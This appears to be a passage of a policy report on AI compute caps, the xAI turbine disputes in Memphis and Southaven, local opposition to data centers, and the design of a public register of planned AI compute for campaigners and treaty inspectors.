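It makes sense to add up all the fuel that countries plan to extract, because each extra tonne of carbon dioxide adds to warming, whichever mine or well it came from. MIRI's and Aguirre's training caps, however, apply to one model at a time. In the same 90 days, the company could use its chips for 6,000 separate runs just below 10²⁴ FLOP. All of them could be legal under MIRI's draft if inspectors approved them, even though together they would use about as much compute as one run at 6,000 times the cap.

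Neither proposal limits the number of chips in the world, so a country could double its data center capacity and still comply with both. MIRI's agreement would let companies keep using existing models on any number of chips, as long as inspectors could monitor them. In Keep the Future Human, Aguirre expects that under his caps AI would remain an enormous industry and smaller models would still need a lot of hardware.

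The company in the example can use the same chips to train a new model or to answer customers' questions with an old one, and outsiders rarely know how a company divides its chips between the two. If the company used only a tenth of the million H100-equivalents for the training run, the run would take about 6 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which is below Aguirre's cap.

For MIRI's cap the division hardly matters, because about 160 H100-equivalents can reach 10²⁴ FLOP in 90 days, and nearly every AI data center is large enough to exceed that. A list of sites could show which companies are able to exceed the cap, but that would be almost all of them, and the list wouldn't show which ones intend to.

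Aguirre's second cap, on computing speed, looks closer to a limit on capacity, but it too applies to a single AI system. The million H100-equivalents perform 7.9 × 10²⁰ FLOP per second, about eight times the cap. A company could divide the chips among eight or more separate systems, and regulators would then have to decide whether systems that exchange information are really separate.

A different bill by Sanders, the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), would limit capacity itself. Introduced in the U.S. Senate in March, it would stop construction of new data centers until Congress passes a law to protect the public from the dangers of AI. Under a complete freeze, the limit would be the capacity already operating.

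That limit allows a calculation much more like the production gap. The 86 sites that Globaia compiled from Epoch AI's data had 13.9 million H100-equivalents operating in September 2026, and Epoch AI projected 51.9 million for January 2028. If the limit were set at the September figure, planned capacity would exceed it by 38 million H100-equivalents, or about 270 percent.

The result depends heavily on how the moratorium treats unfinished sites. If developers could finish them, the gap would be zero, because Epoch AI lists only sites already under construction. Some of the 86 sites are outside the United States, so the moratorium wouldn't apply to them.

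A freeze also isn't based on an estimate of how much compute is safe. The findings in a draft of the bill (U.S. Senate, 2026) quote AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who want to prohibit superintelligence. But today's capacity has no special connection to superintelligence, and a freeze a year later would set a higher limit.

### What a FLOP buys

Even if governments agreed on a cap, they would still need to know how much risk a given amount of compute represents. Aguirre describes compute as a proxy for capability, which is a proxy for risk, but both links are uncertain.

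The best evidence for the first step comes from scaling laws, the formulas that relate training compute to a model's errors in predicting text. Developers use them to forecast a large model's performance from experiments with small ones. But MIRI points out that the error score means little until someone connects it to test results, and then connects those to what the model can do outside a test. Scaling laws also assume that the algorithms and the quality of the data stay the same, and both are improving fast.

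Unlike the carbon in a tonne of coal, the compute needed to reach a given level of capability falls quickly, by a factor of three each year according to a 2024 estimate that Scher and colleagues use. At that rate, matching a model that takes 10²⁵ FLOP to train today would take only 10²⁴ FLOP in about two years. Aguirre cites a similar figure for image recognition, a factor of 2.5 a year.

The current rate may be higher. When MIRI explained its thresholds, it wrote that more recent data appeared to show a much faster trend, though it gave no number. In November 2026 the evaluation group METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. According to Reason, METR attributed most of the acceleration to the use of AI in research and development. METR estimated the models' progress, not the compute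 they need, so its figure can't simply replace the factor of three. But it suggests that an average from before AI did much of the research may be too low.

Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to nearly two years of average progress. Sastry and colleagues note that its inventors used about as much compute and data as earlier researchers had. Someone tracking only large clusters would have had no warning of the change.

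Developers can also improve results after training ends. Since OpenAI's o-series began in 2024, many models work through a problem at length before they answer. A model that uses 100 billion parameters for each token needs roughly 2 × 10¹¹ FLOP per token of output. If it writes 100,000 tokens of reasoning instead of 1,000, it uses 100 times as much compute on that question and may solve a much harder problem. A cap on training compute doesn't count this extra compute.

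The third complication is distillation, in which a developer trains a small model on the outputs of a large one. Suppose a company uses 10²³ FLOP to train a model on answers from another model that took 10²⁶ FLOP to train. The usual method would count only the 10²³ FLOP, a thousandth of the larger model's compute, though the new model may have many of the same skills. Aguirre's method would count both, for a total of slightly more than 10²⁶ FLOP. This better measures what went into the model, but regulators would need to know where the training data came from. The method would be hard to apply to text that another model wrote and somebody else posted online.

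### Lower thresholds, more indicators

One response to these problems is to lower the cap as developers become more efficient. Aguirre's proposed international agency and the technical body in MIRI's agreement could both do this. In an emergency, the head of that body could change a threshold for up to 30 days without approval from the United States and China.

This works only for a few years. If the compute needed for a given capability keeps falling by a factor of three each year, MIRI's two main limits would have to fall like this to have the same effect:

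| Years after the start | Ban on training runs above | Monitoring of clusters above (H100-equivalents) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁴ FLOP | 16 |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10²³ FLOP | 5.3 |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10²³ FLOP | 1.8 |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10²² FLOP | 0.6 |
| 4 | 1.2 × 10²² FLOP | 0.2 |

After three years, inspectors would have to monitor single H100s. After four years, the rule would cover some home computers, since an H100 is only 3 to 10 times as powerful as most of them. The ban's threshold would also be close to 10²² FLOP, a level MIRI chose so that hobbyists wouldn't exceed it by accident. If efficiency improved tenfold each year, this would happen in less than two years.

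Lowering the cap would also make the published gap harder to interpret. A planned run of 6 × 10²⁷ FLOP is 6 times Aguirre's cap, but if the agency cut the cap to a third, the same run would be 18 times the cap. Carbon budgets shrink too, but mostly because of emissions that researchers can measure. An agency that lowered a compute cap would be relying on an estimate of how much algorithms had improved.

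For these reasons, Scher and colleagues want to restrict research as well. Developers with approval for a run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP could use only methods from an approved list, and governments would prohibit research that makes general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train. They think this is feasible because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. If it worked, a FLOP would produce about the same capability each year, much as a tonne of coal produces about the same emissions. But a researcher with a new algorithm is much harder to find than a data center, and Scher and colleagues admit that restricting research is normally a bad idea.

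Regulators could instead use several indicators. Aguirre sorts AI systems into tiers by their strength in autonomy, generality and intelligence. A system strong in two of these would need registration before training, and one strong in all three would need approval of a safety plan. Compute decides only the top tier, where anything above his caps is prohibited. These tiers describe danger better than compute alone, but before training a company can only predict which tier its model will fall into. A measure of the gap between plans and a limit would still have to use compute, the only indicator whose value is known in advance.

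The most convincing reply is that compute works as a first filter. Regulators can use it to pick out the few plans that deserve a closer look, and tests of the finished model can then show whether it is dangerous. The EU uses its threshold in roughly this way. A filter can be useful even if it is quite inaccurate, because the developer of a harmless model that exceeds the threshold only has to do some paperwork. A cap would force the developer to abandon that model, so the number needs to be much more accurate.

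Supporters of a cap can answer that a mistake in the other direction would be far worse. Sastry and colleagues advise using compute controls only for risks that justify acting in advance, and reviewing the controls periodically. Superintelligence would qualify if MIRI is right about it, but governments don't agree on whether MIRI is right.

### Disagreement over the fossil fuel limit

The limit in the Production Gap Report also depends on contested modelling, but it varies much less than MIRI's and Aguirre's caps, which differ by a factor of 1,000. Replacing the median 1.5°C pathway with the International Energy Agency's net zero scenario raises the total fossil fuel allowed in 2030 by about 30 percent. The allowance for coal, where the two differ most, roughly triples.

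Climate researchers who disagree about coal can run their pathways through a climate model and compare the warming. AI researchers can't compare a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP with one of 10²⁷ in this way, because nobody can calculate how likely a catastrophe would be under either.

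## Could a public register of planned compute help a campaign to limit AI?

A public register of planned compute would probably be most useful to people who oppose a particular data center and, later, to inspectors checking an international agreement. Its total would be less useful as a headline number, because governments haven't agreed on a cap to compare it with. Opponents have already stopped dozens of data centers without a register. In Memphis, the best-documented case, the company removed some of its gas turbines but kept expanding its computing.

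### A number for the press

News outlets readily repeat totals about data centers. Data Center Watch, a research project that tracks local opposition, publishes dollar figures for stalled projects, and several outlets have reported them. A register could supply a similar total for planned compute. In September 2026, for example, Epoch AI projected that the capacity of 86 sites would almost quadruple by January 2028.

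A newspaper can print that number without mentioning a cap, but readers cannot tell from the number alone that the growth is too fast. An investor or a minister could treat the growth as good news, much as the White House did with higher fossil fuel production.

Such a number would at least have a national audience. According to a report covered by Fortune (2026), only 8 percent of Americans who oppose data centers live near one, so most opponents must have formed their view from something other than a nearby data center, such as the news or an electricity bill. A figure in H100-equivalents would probably not mean anything to them, since few people know what an H100 is. A comparison with a city's electricity use would be easier to follow, but it would direct attention to power instead of AI.

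### Turbines in Memphis

In June 2024, the Chamber of Commerce in Memphis, Tennessee, announced that Elon Musk's company xAI, now part of SpaceX, would build a supercomputer in the city. The Southern Environmental Law Center's *Inside Memphis’ fight against xAI* gives the most detailed timeline of what followed. The center represented xAI's opponents, so its account is partisan, but other sources confirm the main events.

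Residents soon noticed gas turbines at the site, which xAI later called Colossus 1. In August 2024, the law center asked the Shelby County Health Department for any permits, and the department found none. In January 2025, xAI applied for a permit for 15 turbines.

In April 2025, the center released aerial photographs that showed 35 turbines. The mayor, Paul Young, said that only 15 of them were running. The center arranged another flight with a thermal camera, which found more than 30 running. Hundreds of people attended a public meeting on the permit the next day, and everyone who commented opposed it.

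On 17 June, the center notified xAI that the civil rights organization NAACP intended to sue. xAI then removed the turbines that its application didn't cover, and on 2 July the health department approved the other 15. The Federation of American Scientists counted 12 turbines in a satellite image from October 2025.

xAI had no permit for any of the turbines until July 2025, though it had applied for a permit to run 15. Some accounts report this incorrectly. The Federation of American Scientists writes that xAI was offered permits for 15 temporary turbines in 2024, and Data Center Dynamics reported at the time of the photographs that xAI was permitted to operate 15.

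People disagreed about whether xAI needed a permit for the temporary turbines. According to the Tri-State Defender, a Memphis newspaper, the turbines ran under a 364-day exemption, and the health department's lawyer said the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had told the department that the turbines needed no permit. xAI's lawyer called the law on temporary turbines "clear as mud". In December 2025, the county's air pollution board voted 6 to 1 to dismiss an appeal against xAI's permit, without deciding whether the earlier turbines had been legal. A month later, the EPA stated that even portable or temporary turbines require permits.

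It is also unclear how much the photographs contributed to the turbines' removal. The threat of a lawsuit came after the photographs and depended partly on them. But xAI had begun to install turbines in the summer of 2024, so a 364-day exemption would have started to run out at about the time it removed them. xAI also needed the turbines less, since by May 2025 the local utility was supplying the site with 150 megawatts and expected to double that in the fall. The photographs probably helped, mainly because they replaced a rumor with a count that officials couldn't easily deny.

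xAI then used unpermitted turbines again just across the state line. On 16 July 2025, the day the law center appealed against the Memphis permit, an xAI affiliate called MZX Tech bought a former power plant site in Southaven, Mississippi. It now supplies Colossus 2, xAI's second Memphis data center. Mississippi's environmental regulator told xAI that month that the turbines would be exempt because they sat on trailers and would stay for less than a year, as Stan (2026), in *xAI loses bid to dismiss NAACP lawsuit over Mississippi gas turbines*, reports. Neighbors began to complain about the noise in November, which was the first public sign that turbines were running there.

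In February 2026, the NAACP warned xAI that it would sue over 27 turbines. Earthjustice, another legal group in the case, says in *NAACP Asks Court for Emergency Action to Stop Illegal Air Pollution* that the company responded by adding six more. Mississippi approved a permit for 41 turbines in March, and the NAACP sued in April.

Kolodny (2026) reported in *Justice department seeks dismissal of Clean Air Act suit against xAI* that the Justice Department asked the court to dismiss the suit on national security grounds. The court refused on 19 October, according to Earthjustice's *Judge throws out U.S. DOJ attempt to deny communities' day in court* (2026). On 30 October, the court rejected xAI's own motion and ruled that the turbines aren't exempt as "mobile sources". The case can now go ahead, but the ruling didn't set a penalty.

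The NAACP is seeking up to $124,426 a day from xAI for each violation. A single violation lasting a year would cost xAI up to about $45 million, roughly 0.1 percent of what Epoch AI estimates a one-gigawatt site costs. If the court counted each of the 27 turbines as a separate violation, the total could reach about $1.2 billion, or 3 percent. A company in a hurry might accept either penalty.

The Memphis campaign had advantages that a campaign against planned compute would lack. Its opponents had a specific site to oppose, a law to enforce in the Clean Air Act, an existing organization, and lawyers. They could also compare 35 turbines with 15, much like the production gap, although 15 was only the number xAI had asked for.

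None of this limited AI, and Colossus 2 has since become the largest data center in Epoch AI's database. The plaintiffs in the lawsuit are asking for permits, penalties and the best available pollution controls, according to Earthjustice's *Illegal Pollution from Data Center Power Plants Shouldn’t Harm Our Communities*. xAI could meet all of these demands and continue to train models. Opponents would need a law about chips or training runs to limit the computing itself.

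### How many projects have opponents stopped?

Data Center Watch, whose counts are the most widely reported, found that local opposition blocked or stalled at least 48 US projects, worth $156 billion, in 2025, according to Fortune (2026). Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026* (2026) counted at least 75 in the first three months of 2026. TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026) reported its count of 45 for the second quarter.

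Two other firms count only cancellations. Heatmap Pro found 25 in 2025, up from six in 2024, according to Gizmodo's *Data Center Project Cancellations Quadrupled in 2025 as Locals Fight Back* (2026). Relae counted 16 in the third quarter of 2026, up from seven a year earlier, according to McLaren's *Data center cancellations double* (2026).

| Period | Counted by | What it includes | Projects | Size |
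|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | Data Center Watch | Blocked or delayed | 48 | $156 billion |
| 2025 | Heatmap Pro | Canceled | 25 | 4.7 GW |
| January to March 2026 | Data Center Watch | Blocked or delayed | 75 | $130 billion |
| April to June 2026 | Data Center Watch | Blocked or delayed | 45 | $68 billion |
| July to September 2026 | Relae | Canceled | 16 | $64 billion |

The firms count different things, so the table doesn't show a steady trend. The drop from 45 projects to 16 mostly reflects the switch from "blocked or delayed" to "canceled". Relae's $64 billion for one quarter happens to equal the two-year total in Data Center Watch's earlier report, *$64 billion of data center projects have been blocked or delayed*, so the two are easy to confuse. Only $18 billion of the earlier total was for blocked projects.

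A delayed project may still go ahead. Residents of Saline, Michigan, voted against a $16 billion data center, and construction began a few weeks later. Delays can also have causes other than opposition. Semafor's *Data centers hit by power delays, equipment shortages* (2026) cites a forecast by the data firm Sightline Climate that limited power and possible equipment shortages would delay 30 to 50 percent of the projects due in 2026.

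Data Center Watch also has a commercial interest in the subject. Its owner, the consulting firm 10a Labs, helps clients judge the political risks to large data centers, and they have more reason to pay if the risks look serious. The counts may still be right, but most readers can't check them because the project-level data are for sale. Relae's figures are more informative about how opponents win. Of its 16 canceled projects, local governments formally rejected seven and stopped four with zoning bans, and developers withdrew the other five.

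The losses are noticeable but not large compared with the whole industry. The 4.7 gigawatts canceled in 2025 are close to the nearly 6 gigawatts that developers opened worldwide that year, but about 4 percent of the 106 gigawatts that BloombergNEF analysts expect US data centers to need by 2035. The largest US technology companies budgeted $725 billion for capital spending in 2026, mostly for data centers. Industrial Info Resources' *U.S. Data Center Construction Starts Still Soaring* reports that companies are starting new projects at a rising rate despite the cancellations.

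A canceled project can also reappear elsewhere, as OpenAI promised for the capacity it dropped from its Abilene expansion. Estimating how much compute opponents have prevented would therefore require tracking each company's plans across sites, which a register could do but a count of canceled projects can't.

### Power bills and loss of control

People who oppose data centers mostly have local reasons. Data Center Watch lists higher utility bills, water use, noise, property values and the loss of green space. Fortune (2026) quotes a resident, Lorraine McAvoy, who objected that a utility's customers, not the developer, pay for new infrastructure. The number of active opposition groups rose from 396 at the end of 2025 to 833 three months later.

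People worried about loss of control have a different aim. In *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a talk about an early version of MIRI's draft treaty, MIRI's Aaron Scher (2025) argued that the limit has to be global because a superintelligence developed anywhere would threaten people everywhere. On this view, moving a data center to another county doesn't reduce the danger, and neither does running it well, making it quieter or having it pay its own power bill.

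The two groups can still help each other for a while. Local opposition can delay projects, which could give researchers some of the time Scher thinks they may need to learn how to build AI safely. Local groups could gain national allies and money. Adam McKay, who directed *Don't Look Up*, and Philip Eubanks, who leads the Climate Emergency Fund, argue that communities are winning these fights and that funders should back them. The fund has put half its money into local groups, according to BriefTea's *US data center projects worth $200 billion stalled*. But this support comes from climate campaigners, so it doesn't show that local groups would equally welcome people worried about superintelligence.

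Senator Sanders's proposed moratorium on new data centers could appeal to both groups. But the alliance could end as soon as a developer offers a good enough deal. In August 2025, the Memphis City Council set aside a quarter of the tax revenue from xAI for the neighborhoods closest to its sites. The money compensates residents but also gives them a reason to want the data centers to stay open.

Local opponents might also want more efficient chips, which use less power and water per calculation. Someone who wants to limit compute has little reason to welcome these chips, because they allow more calculation at the same site.

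Campaigners on AI risk would therefore do better to be open about their reasons. If they argued mainly about water and then opposed a site that used almost none, residents and officials would have reason to distrust them. A register could serve both groups even if they disagreed, as long as it listed power and compute separately.

Local groups would gain most from information about a company's record elsewhere. Residents of Southaven could have learned in July 2025 that the new owner of their old power plant site was linked to xAI, and that xAI had just removed unpermitted turbines in Memphis. Instead, they found out from the noise about four months later. A database that adds sites only after construction starts would have listed this one too late to help residents oppose the purchase, but they could have learned of the project from it before all 27 turbines arrived.

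### Lawmakers and investors

Lawmakers have acted without a register. By Data Center Watch's count, state legislators filed more than 300 data center bills in the first six weeks of 2026, with statewide moratoriums proposed in 14 states. Maine came within one House vote of adopting a moratorium. *Briefing 09/24/2026* (Data Center Watch, 2026) reports that governments increasingly restrict data centers before anyone proposes a specific project. It links to New York's moratorium on very large new data centers and Cleveland's pause on new standalone ones.

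Better information could help lawmakers decide how much power their states need. If a utility builds a power plant for a data center that never opens, it may try to recover the cost from its other customers. According to Sightline Climate, 26 percent of 110 data center projects planned for 2025 were late, and developers of another 10 percent quietly changed their target dates. In February 2026, according to Axios, up to 11 gigawatts of capacity due that year showed no sign of construction, even though data centers typically take 12 to 18 months to build. A public record of missed dates would help a state regulator question a utility's forecast.

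Investors could use the same record to see which announcements are realistic, though many already pay for this information. The research firm SemiAnalysis, for example, sells a model of data center construction based partly on satellite images. A free version would matter more to smaller investors, and it could make construction cheaper by helping them avoid projects that are likely to fail. Developers could also use a list of local disputes to choose towns with no organized opposition, which could easily increase how much compute companies build.

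### A baseline for an agreement

Countries that agree to limit AI will need to know how much compute exists and where it is. Scher thinks inspectors could find large data centers fairly easily, partly because companies like to advertise them. He is much less sure about small ones. His plan would require owners to declare their chips and let countries request inspections of suspected secret sites.

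A register would give inspectors a list to compare with those declarations. It would be even more useful alongside a count of new chips. Scher estimates that about three factories make all the processor dies for AI chips, so inspectors could count what leaves them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the factories have shipped the equivalent of 30 million H100s and the register lists locations for 14 million. Inspectors would then have to account for the other 16 million, some of which would be in small data centers, some in storage and some perhaps in secret facilities.

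Starting before any agreement exists would also help capture details that are visible only during construction. The Federation of American Scientists notes that images taken during construction can show how a company plans to arrange its rows of computers, which the roof later hides. Archives keep many old images, but only from days when a satellite happened to photograph the site in enough detail.

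Governments with their own spy satellites would rely on those more than on a public list. But an independent record would help other countries and the public by making it harder for the United States and China to agree on a convenient baseline, such as one that leaves out a favored company's new site.

Even a perfect list of buildings wouldn't show whether companies were obeying a training cap. Scher describes several ways to check, none of which is ready. Chips could report their own work, but current ones aren't secure enough against a government that owns them and wants to cheat. Companies could give inspectors records of their calculations to repeat in part. Or inspectors could divide a data center into small groups of chips, such as 64, and restrict the connections between them. This would slow large training runs much more than answering users' questions, because training needs a lot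 of communication between groups and answering questions needs very little. The restriction would work less well if developers learned to train with less communication.

### Could a register make things worse?

A published total might encourage rivals to build more. A company that sees a competitor's plans may expand its own, but this effect would probably be small because companies can already buy this information or examine satellite images themselves. The danger is greater in politics, where a politician could use a foreign total to argue for subsidies. The register would also be least reliable for comparing countries. Epoch AI could verify so few Chinese sites that a low total for China might only mean that researchers hadn't found its data centers. The people running the register could reduce this risk by refusing to rank countries until it covers them about equally well.

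A register might also give free publicity to companies that want to look big. Khazna's early announcements in Ajman show how tempting it is to claim progress ahead of time. But exaggeration would be more embarrassing if the register showed every announced figure next to what images confirm and kept old completion dates visible.

Someone could use a list of sites to plan an attack. Large data centers are hard to hide, and much of the information about them is already public. For example, Memphis's utility published an annotated satellite image of the substations at Colossus 1. But collecting such details in one place saves an attacker work. A register could give a site's location and total power but leave out labeled images of its substations and fuel supplies, which campaigners seldom need. Outsiders would then find it harder to check some estimates.

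Disclosure could push construction to places that require less disclosure. The Southaven purchase is some evidence for this, because Mississippi gave xAI a more favorable answer about permits just as opponents were appealing in Tennessee. But xAI had announced Colossus 2 a month before the law center published its photographs, it needed power for the site anyway, and the data center stayed in Memphis. A register that listed a company's sites in every state and country, and the power plants that supply them, would make such moves easier to see, although it couldn't prevent them.

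The most far-reaching objection is that a register might lead to strict compute controls, which some people who take the dangers of AI seriously think could do more harm than good. Whoever decided how the world used its chips would have enormous power, and a government that was already weakening democracy could use it to stay in office permanently. Inspectors can monitor uranium, which supporters of controls often compare with chips, without monitoring the people who use the electricity it produces. But AI chips have so many uses that inspectors might have to look at what businesses and individuals do with them. Nobody has yet found a reliable way to identify the dangerous uses while keeping the rest private.

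Supporters can reply that their rules would apply mainly to companies, because few individuals own enough chips, and that Scher's restricted connections wouldn't require inspectors to read anyone's data. This reply is only partly convincing, because the restriction is untested and the treaty would also limit research, which is harder to police without intruding on people. People who expect superintelligence to kill everyone may accept these risks, but those who think that unlikely could reasonably see the controls as the greater danger.

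The objection is much weaker against a register of very large data centers. Such a register doesn't give anyone power over chips or require information about customers, and it lets the public see what governments and companies can already find out. To keep the register this limited, its operators should exclude private owners of small numbers of chips, even if a later treaty would cover them.

### What a minimal register would contain

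The cases above suggest a short list of entries for each site:

| Entry | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| Owner, operator, likely user and their affiliates | Links a purchase by MZX Tech to xAI |
| Location and stage, from announcement to operation | Gives residents a chance to act before construction |
| Expected dates, including earlier ones | Shows delays and false claims |
| Power for IT equipment and for the whole facility | Prevents errors when adding up sites |
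| Generators and permits, including at power plants elsewhere | Gives local groups a legal limit to check |
| Estimated H100-equivalents, with a range | Allows comparison with a cap, if governments agree on one |
| Source and date of each figure | Lets readers check it and see when it is out of date |

Epoch AI already publishes much of what a public register of planned compute would contain. The register would mainly add projects that haven't broken ground and the permit status of their power supply. It should total these early projects separately, because many will never be built. A register based on public evidence can't include training runs, so those would have to wait for a disclosure law.

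A neutral research body would be better placed to run the register than a campaign group. Epoch AI corrected two of its largest estimates after people in the industry shared information, and companies would probably share less with an organization that wanted to stop them from building. Lawmakers and foreign governments would also find it harder to dismiss a neutral body's figures. But a neutral body would have to serve developers and investors as readily as their opponents, and it might hesitate to publish something that would make it lose a source.

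Campaign groups have done some things better. The Southern Environmental Law Center requested records, watched a single site for two years and arranged a second flight when the mayor disputed the first, which a researcher responsible for a hundred sites is unlikely to do. The center's photographs were convincing even though everyone knew which side it was on, because anyone could count the turbines. Its claim that the turbines were illegal was more contested, which is a good reason for a register to record the permits and leave the legal conclusions to others.

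The research body could maintain the data and publish its methods, while campaigners send it permits and photographs, check local entries and make their own comparisons with whichever cap they support. The Federation of American Scientists recommends that state governments and civil society groups use satellite images to check what developers are doing. A shared register would save them from repeating each other's work.

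Whoever runs the register will need money for updates more than for the launch. Without regular updates, the register will go out of date as the Global Registry of Fossil Fuels did, but within months instead of years.
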